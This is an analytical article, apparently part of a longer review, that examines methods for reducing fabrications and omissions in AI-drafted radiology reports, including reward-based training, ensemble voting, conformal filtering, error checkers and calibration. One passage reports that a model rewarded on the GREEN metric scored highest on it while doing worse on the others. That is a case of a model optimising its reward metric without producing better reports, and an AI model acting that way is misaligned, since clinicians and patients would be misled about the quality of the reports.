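Radiologists' own impressions are unlikely to settle the question. The NV-Reason-CT survey asked readers whether the AI had biased them toward incorrect conclusions, but a reader who missed a finding because the draft omitted it would not know. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* describes a trial in which five radiologists accepted more drafts over time. They may have learned that the drafts were good or started checking them less carefully.

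### Drafting a report and flagging one finding

Northwestern also used its generated reports to flag patients who might need urgent treatment for an unexpected pneumothorax. In a trial that sent no alerts to doctors, a program screened the text of 97,651 reports and flagged 78, of which 56 described a real pneumothorax. The program caught 24 of the 33 cases that met the criteria for urgent attention. In eight of the nine cases it missed, the radiologist had called the pneumothorax small, suspected or uncertain.

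A flag of this kind is a yes/no answer about one condition, so a hospital or regulator can judge it by sensitivity and specificity. Huang and colleagues cite sensitivities of 63% to 90% and specificities of 98% to 100% for commercial pneumothorax detectors, which classify the image directly. A drafted report has no comparable pair of numbers because it contains many statements and can omit many others.

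In their 2023 preprint, Tanno and colleagues counted more than 200 commercial AI products for radiology approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and noted that the vast majority only classified or measured specific conditions. Developers of report-writing models have often limited their claims. Mall and colleagues released their July 2026 report on Harrison.Rad 1.5 for research purposes only, and Sharma and colleagues expect a radiologist to verify every finding before signing a MAIRA-X draft.

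## What makes generated text more reliable, and at what cost?

A method for improving drafts should reduce both fabrications and omissions, but most methods researchers have tested clearly reduce only one. Some reduce fabrications by removing findings, including true ones.

### Learning from a stronger model's captions

Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 to teach MedGemma 4B to write better captions. GPT-5 labelled and described retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin lesions from public collections. The team kept a description only if its label exactly matched the dataset's, which left 1,676 images with captions. Five of the 15 chest X-ray classes dropped out because GPT-5 labelled too few of their images correctly. The team then trained MedGemma to reproduce 1,173 of the captions and tested it on 168 other images.

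| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (50) | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Skin (68) | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Chest X-ray (50) | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Label accuracy and text quality both improved, but not in proportion. Skin images had the largest gain in accuracy (34 points) but the smallest in faithfulness (13 points). On retinal images, accuracy rose by only 10 points (five images), while faithfulness rose by 27. The pattern depends on the text score used, since skin captions gained the most in answer correctness, another RAGAS score, rising from 0.28 to 0.56.

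The faithfulness scores compare MedGemma's captions with GPT-5's captions, not with the images. If GPT-5 invented a hemorrhage and MedGemma learned to do the same, the claim would count as faithful, while a true detail that GPT-5 left out would count as unsupported. The filter checked only the label, so a caption with the right label and an invented detail could stay in the training data. The test images had passed the same filter, which excluded every image that GPT-5 mislabelled, probably the harder ones. Even on the remaining images, GPT-5's captions did not support 43% to 55% of the claims in the improved captions.

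The paper's label scores also contain contradictions. For skin images, the results table gives an F1 of 0.49 after training, but the text gives 0.42. In five of the table's six rows, F1 equals precision to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The text also reports gains in balanced accuracy on chest X-rays, but balanced accuracy is the average recall over the classes, which fell from 0.67 to 0.58.

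This kind of training needs no radiologist and adjusts only a small set of added weights, but the smaller model can inherit the teacher model's errors.

### Rewarding whole reports

Training on captions still rewards a model for predicting one word at a time. Reinforcement learning can reward the finished report instead. In a common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several reports on the same X-ray and a program scores each one. Training then makes reports with a positive "advantage" more likely:

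advantage = (report's score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation

If four reports score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the best has an advantage of about 1.4. Every word in that report gets the same credit, even if one of its sentences is false.

In *HERO*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide the credit more finely. Their model first writes its findings as free text, which they treat as its reasoning, and then lists its diagnoses as 14 labels. They compute a separate advantage for each part. Within each part, disease names and other rare words get more weight than common ones. Training updates are also smaller when the listed diagnoses disagree with the reference labels or lack support in the written findings. A drawback of weighting by rarity is that "no", one of the most common words in radiology reports, presumably gets little weight, although it can reverse the meaning of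 a sentence.

The table compares four kinds of training on MIMIC-CXR. Micro F1 is the F1 score calculated from the pooled decisions on all 14 labels, which a program extracted from the text.

| Training | GREEN | RadGraph F1 | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.498 | 0.320 | 0.550 |
| Preference for reports with high GREEN scores | 0.568 | 0.284 | 0.473 |
| Plain GRPO | 0.483 | 0.317 | 0.558 |
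| HERO | 0.498 | 0.354 | 0.574 |

The model trained on GREEN scored highest on GREEN but lowest on the other two metrics, so a gain on the rewarded metric is weak evidence of a better report. HERO beat plain GRPO by 3.7 points of RadGraph F1, more than the gain of under one point that MedGemma's developers attribute to reinforcement learning. HERO's advantage did not fully carry over to IU-Xray, where it had a RadGraph F1 of 0.306, compared with 0.385 for R2GenCMN, a specialist report generator.

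Zhao and colleagues also scored each model's label list and its text on the same X-rays. HERO's micro F1 was 0.607 for labels and 0.574 for text, a gap of 3 points. InternVL-3.5, a much larger general model with no training on this task, scored 0.584 and 0.404, a gap of 18 points. But LLaVA-1.5 with ordinary fine-tuning also had a gap of only 3 points (0.580 and 0.550), so HERO's special rewards do not explain its small gap. Each model wrote its findings before listing labels, so it could also have copied the labels from its own text.

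Rewarding agreement between findings and diagnoses had little room to help, since the two already agreed closely in LLaVA-1.5, with an F1 of 0.96. HERO raised this to 0.98. It reduced omissions more, both describing and listing 61% of the findings present in the reference labels, compared with 48% for LLaVA-1.5. Fabrication barely changed, with 51.0% of the findings that HERO's text described as present or possible unsupported by the reference labels, compared with 51.5% for LLaVA-1.5. These two figures do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that HERO substantially mitigates hallucinations.

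The training takes more computation than ordinary fine-tuning because the model generates several reports per image. It also relies on CheXbert to extract the labels, and Zhao and colleagues warn that training could amplify CheXbert's mistakes.

### Strengthening the link to the image

Chang, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Enhancing Medical Large Vision-Language Models via Alignment Distillation*, tried to improve how the language model represents the image. In LLaVA-Med 1.5, they found that the vectors for liver cancer overlapped heavily with those for healthy liver and nearby organs. Their method, MedAlign, guides training with a medical image encoder. If the encoder gives two patches of liver a similarity of 0.9 and LLaVA-Med gives them 0.5, training penalizes the difference. A second penalty pushes the model's attention towards the regions the encoder weights most.

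MedAlign raised CheXbert scores on MIMIC-CXR reports from 25.0 to 25.7 for LLaVA-Med and from 27.6 to 29.5 for HuatuoGPT-Vision. These gains are small, perhaps partly because MedAlign keeps each model's own encoder and so cannot recover detail that the encoder never captured.

Chang and colleagues also tested seven methods that leave the trained model unchanged but alter how it chooses words or distributes attention. Some favor words that become more likely when the model has the image. The baseline was beam search, which keeps several partial texts as it generates and returns the most probable one. Across two models and two datasets, only one of the methods' 28 CheXbert scores was higher than the beam search score. The team had an interest in showing that rival methods were weak, but the result gives little reason to expect these methods to help much with medical reports.

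### Asking narrower questions

A hospital can also ask the model yes/no questions about named findings instead of requesting an open-ended report. Wang and Li recommend such questions, but their test asked about only one finding per X-ray, and a full checklist gives the model more chances to make an error. If a model had a specificity of 74%, equal to the best balanced accuracy in that test, and answered 12 questions about a healthy patient, it would wrongly answer yes to about three of them (12 × 0.26).

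A checklist prevents a model from skipping a finding, which was the main weakness of the CT reports. But someone has to write the list in advance, and the generated text omits any finding that is not on it.

### Combining several models

Wang and Li also combined the six models in HalluCXR by letting them vote on each of 12 findings. The table shows how the results changed with the number of votes required. The last two rows use weighted votes. One gives more weight to models whose stated confidence was closer to their accuracy, and the other to models that had been more precise about that finding.

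| Rule for reporting a finding | Absent findings reported | Present findings omitted | Reported findings that were present |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one model | 32.9% | 12.4% | 29.3% |
| At least two | 14.9% | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| At least three | 5.4% | 53.0% | 57.6% |
| At least four | 0.8% | 72.7% | 84.6% |
| Weighted by calibration | 9.9% | 35.8% | 50.1% |
| Weighted by past precision | 5.0% | 51.9% | 59.9% |

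The widely quoted reduction in fabrication of up to 84.8% is the fall from 32.9% to 5.0%. It compares the best weighted vote with a rule that reports a finding if any of the six models mentions it. Nobody would use that rule in practice, so the figure does not show how much better the ensemble is than a single model. Omissions rose from 12.4% to 51.9%. At these rates, 100 X-rays would produce about 340 fabrications and 20 omissions under the any-mention rule, and about 52 fabrications and 84 omissions under the weighted vote. Four in ten findings reported by the vote were not present on the X-ray.

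Voting works best when models make different mistakes. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.11 to 0.82 and was highest for Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT, the two models that tended to answer "yes". When two models' errors are this similar, the second model's vote adds little. Three well-chosen models kept 99.9% of the F1 of all six at half the cost. Voting produces a list of findings rather than a report, so the side, size and wording of each finding must come from another source.

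### Deleting doubtful claims

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can limit how often a text contains a false claim, whatever model wrote it. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* applies it to image descriptions and reports in five steps:

1. Collect generated reports, split them into claims, and mark each claim true or false.
2. Give each claim a confidence score, such as how well it matches the image.
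3. In each report, find the highest-scoring false claim. Deleting everything up to that score would leave only true claims.
4. Choose a cut-off that would have worked for the desired share of these reports.
5. In every new report, delete all claims that do not score above the cut-off.

With n checked reports and an allowed failure rate α, the cut-off is the k-th smallest of the scores from step 3, where

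k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Suppose a hospital has nine checked reports and allows 20% of filtered reports to contain a false claim. Then k is 10 × 0.8, or 8. The highest false scores in the nine reports, in order, are 0 (no false claim), 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.81. The eighth is 0.62, so that is the cut-off. A new report makes four claims:

| Claim | Score | Result |
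|---|---|---|
| Left pleural effusion | 0.83 | kept |
| Enlarged heart | 0.66 | kept |
| Small right pneumothorax | 0.58 | deleted |
| No rib fracture | 0.47 | deleted |

If the new report comes from the same source as the other nine, its highest false score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when the scores are ranked together. It exceeds the cut-off only if it ranks in the top two, which happens 20% of the time, so at least 80% of filtered reports will contain no false claim. To guarantee 95%, the hospital would need at least 19 reports, because with nine, k would be 10 and there would be no tenth score to use as the cut-off.

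The guarantee does not cover omissions. If the small pneumothorax in the example was real, the filter turned a correct report into a dangerous one, yet the result still counts as a success, as does any empty report. The 80% is also an average over patients. If three-quarters of the X-rays are normal, the filter could meet the target with 95% of normal reports and only 35% of abnormal ones free of false claims.

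What the method counts as true also depends on who or what marks the claims. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* used GPT-4o to compare claims by MAIRA-2 and two other models with the radiologist's report. GPT-4o gave three penalty points for a contradiction, two for an implausible addition and one for a plausible addition. MAIRA-2's unfiltered reports had a median of seven points. Allowing three points instead of none more than halved the share of reports that the filter emptied completely, but it also meant that a filtered report could contradict the radiologist once.

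How much text the filter keeps depends on the score it uses. It kept more of MAIRA-2's claims when it scored them with BiomedCLIP, a small model that matches images to text, than when it used MAIRA-2's own word probabilities. A good classifier can therefore make generated text more useful even if it doesn't generate text itself.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested this kind of filter on biographies, mathematics and search questions, without images. Strict settings often left empty or uninformative answers. The guarantee also failed when new questions differed from the checked ones. A hospital that buys a new scanner or starts treating sicker patients may face the same problem and would need to check a new set of reports.

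### Offering several reports

A different conformal method returns a set of reports that should include at least one acceptable report. In November 2026, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues tested two versions in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*. For each of 97 studies, radiologists checked ten generated reports against the images. They ignored clinically unimportant errors and accepted 39.4% of the generated reports. By the same standard, they rejected 30 of the 97 original reports.

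The team set the cut-offs with CheXbert F1, as earlier work had done, and aimed for an acceptable report in 70% of the sets. One version reached 67% to 68% with about five reports per set, a shortfall too small to mean much with 97 studies. The other reached 75% to 76% but returned nearly all ten reports, and a doctor could take longer to work out which one was right than to write a new report. In one setting, the method returned all ten reports every time and reached 77%. No selection method could have done better there, because the model had written no acceptable report for the other 23% of studies.

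CheXbert F1 also matched radiologists' judgments poorly. Its rank correlation with them was −0.13, indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.70 for GREEN. A conformal guarantee based on CheXbert labels is mathematically valid, but it covers only agreement with those labels, not whether a radiologist would accept the report.

### Checking a report against a classifier

Filtering can only remove claims, whereas a separate checker can also point to a missing finding. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) introduced RAD-LINTER, a two-stage checker, in November. An image classifier scores nine findings from 0 to 1, then a small language model reads the report and the scores and flags any disagreement. For example, it flags a possible omission if the effusion score is high but the report does not mention an effusion, and a possible fabrication if the score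 is low but the report describes one.

The team first tested checkers on reports with inserted errors. A model given only the report, and no information about the image, reached an F1 of 90.5, so the inserted errors had evidently left clues in the text. A report in which a radiologist has overlooked an effusion contains no such clue, because it reads like a report on a patient without an effusion.

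For the main test, the team therefore left the reports unchanged and varied the scores. They took one report that affirmed a finding and one that did not, and paired each with a high and a low score for that finding, taken from other patients. The score matches the report in two of the four pairs. A checker that sees only the report must give the same answer for both scores, so it gets exactly 50% right. RAD-LINTER classified 98.5% of the 524 pairs correctly, while a program that searched for keywords and negations got 80.5%. The same language model without special training got 52.7%.

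The 98.5% shows that RAD-LINTER can compare a report with a list of scores. It does not show that it can find real errors, for several reasons:

- **The answer key is automatic.** If the classifier wrongly gives effusion a high score, flagging a correct report counts as a success.
- **The cases are clear.** Every tested finding had a score of at least 0.6 or at most 0.2, and no pair disagreed on more than one finding.
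- **The range is narrow.** Three-quarters of the groups concerned an enlarged heart or collapsed lung tissue, and none concerned pneumothorax. The nine scores contain nothing about side, size or misplaced tubes.

On a second set, which included reports with more ambiguous wording, accuracy fell to 93.4%. The final score may be somewhat too high because the team revised its training method after a first version scored only 51% to 59% on the main test.

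The image classifier will probably matter more than the language model in practice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports contain an error that the scores reveal, and the scores are misleading for 10% of the other 950. A checker that compared reports and scores perfectly would raise 50 true flags and 95 false ones. Radiologists would have to check nearly three flags for each real error, and might start to ignore the flags. Cheng and colleagues plan to pair each image with its own report and have radiologists judge the flags.

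### Making stated confidence meaningful

If a model's confidence matched its accuracy, a hospital could send low-confidence answers to a doctor. In HalluCXR, Qwen2-VL rated its confidence at 100% for 89% of its outputs, and 74% of those outputs contained an error.

In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) found that all eight general models they tested in April were overconfident. They asked each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 95% confidence but was right only 65% of the time. Larger models were no better calibrated on average, and asking for step-by-step reasoning did not consistently help. Overconfidence was greater on open questions than on closed ones.

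A simple correction called Platt scaling worked much better. It takes a set of answers that someone has already marked and fits two numbers, a and b, in the formula

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × stated confidence + b))

If a is 4 and b is −3.2, a stated confidence of 95% becomes 65%, and 90% becomes 60%. For models with seven or eight billion parameters, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on open questions fell from 42 points to 4.

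However, the correction doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. A wrong answer at 95% still ranks above a right one at 90%, so if the hospital could review only a fixed number of answers, it would review the same ones as before. A model can also be well calibrated without any skill. If it answered "yes" to all of Wang and Li's yes/no questions with 79% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated, because "yes" was right 79% of the time.

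To rank answers better by confidence, Byun and colleagues added a second signal. They compared a model's answers to the original image with its answers to a slightly altered copy, and lowered the confidence when the pattern suggested a hallucination. On open questions, this raised the area under the curve for separating right from wrong answers by 7.3 points on average. Most of the benefit required only 10 to 25 labeled examples, but the method needed 20 extra answers for every question. That is practical when answers are about eight tokens long, but generating 20 versions of a full report would take far more computation. A doctor also couldn't tell from a single confidence value which of a report's dozen findings to check.

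### Retrieving reference text

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model relevant documents along with the question. In Chen and colleagues' tests without images, reference text consistently improved answers. The benefit was large for biographies and search questions, where a model may not know the facts. With a reference page about a little-known person, Qwen3 4B did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test always supplied the right document, which a real system will not always find.

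In medicine, retrieval can correct a wrong dose or an outdated guideline in a model's output, but guidelines contain no information about whether a particular patient's X-ray shows an effusion. If the model misreads the image, retrieval may even make the mistake more convincing by adding accurate text about the wrong disease.

Lee and colleagues plan a system that would use MedGemma's captions as search queries, but they have not yet tested the search. After fine-tuning, MedGemma still gave the wrong label for 39 of the 68 skin images, so the search queries for those images would name the wrong condition.
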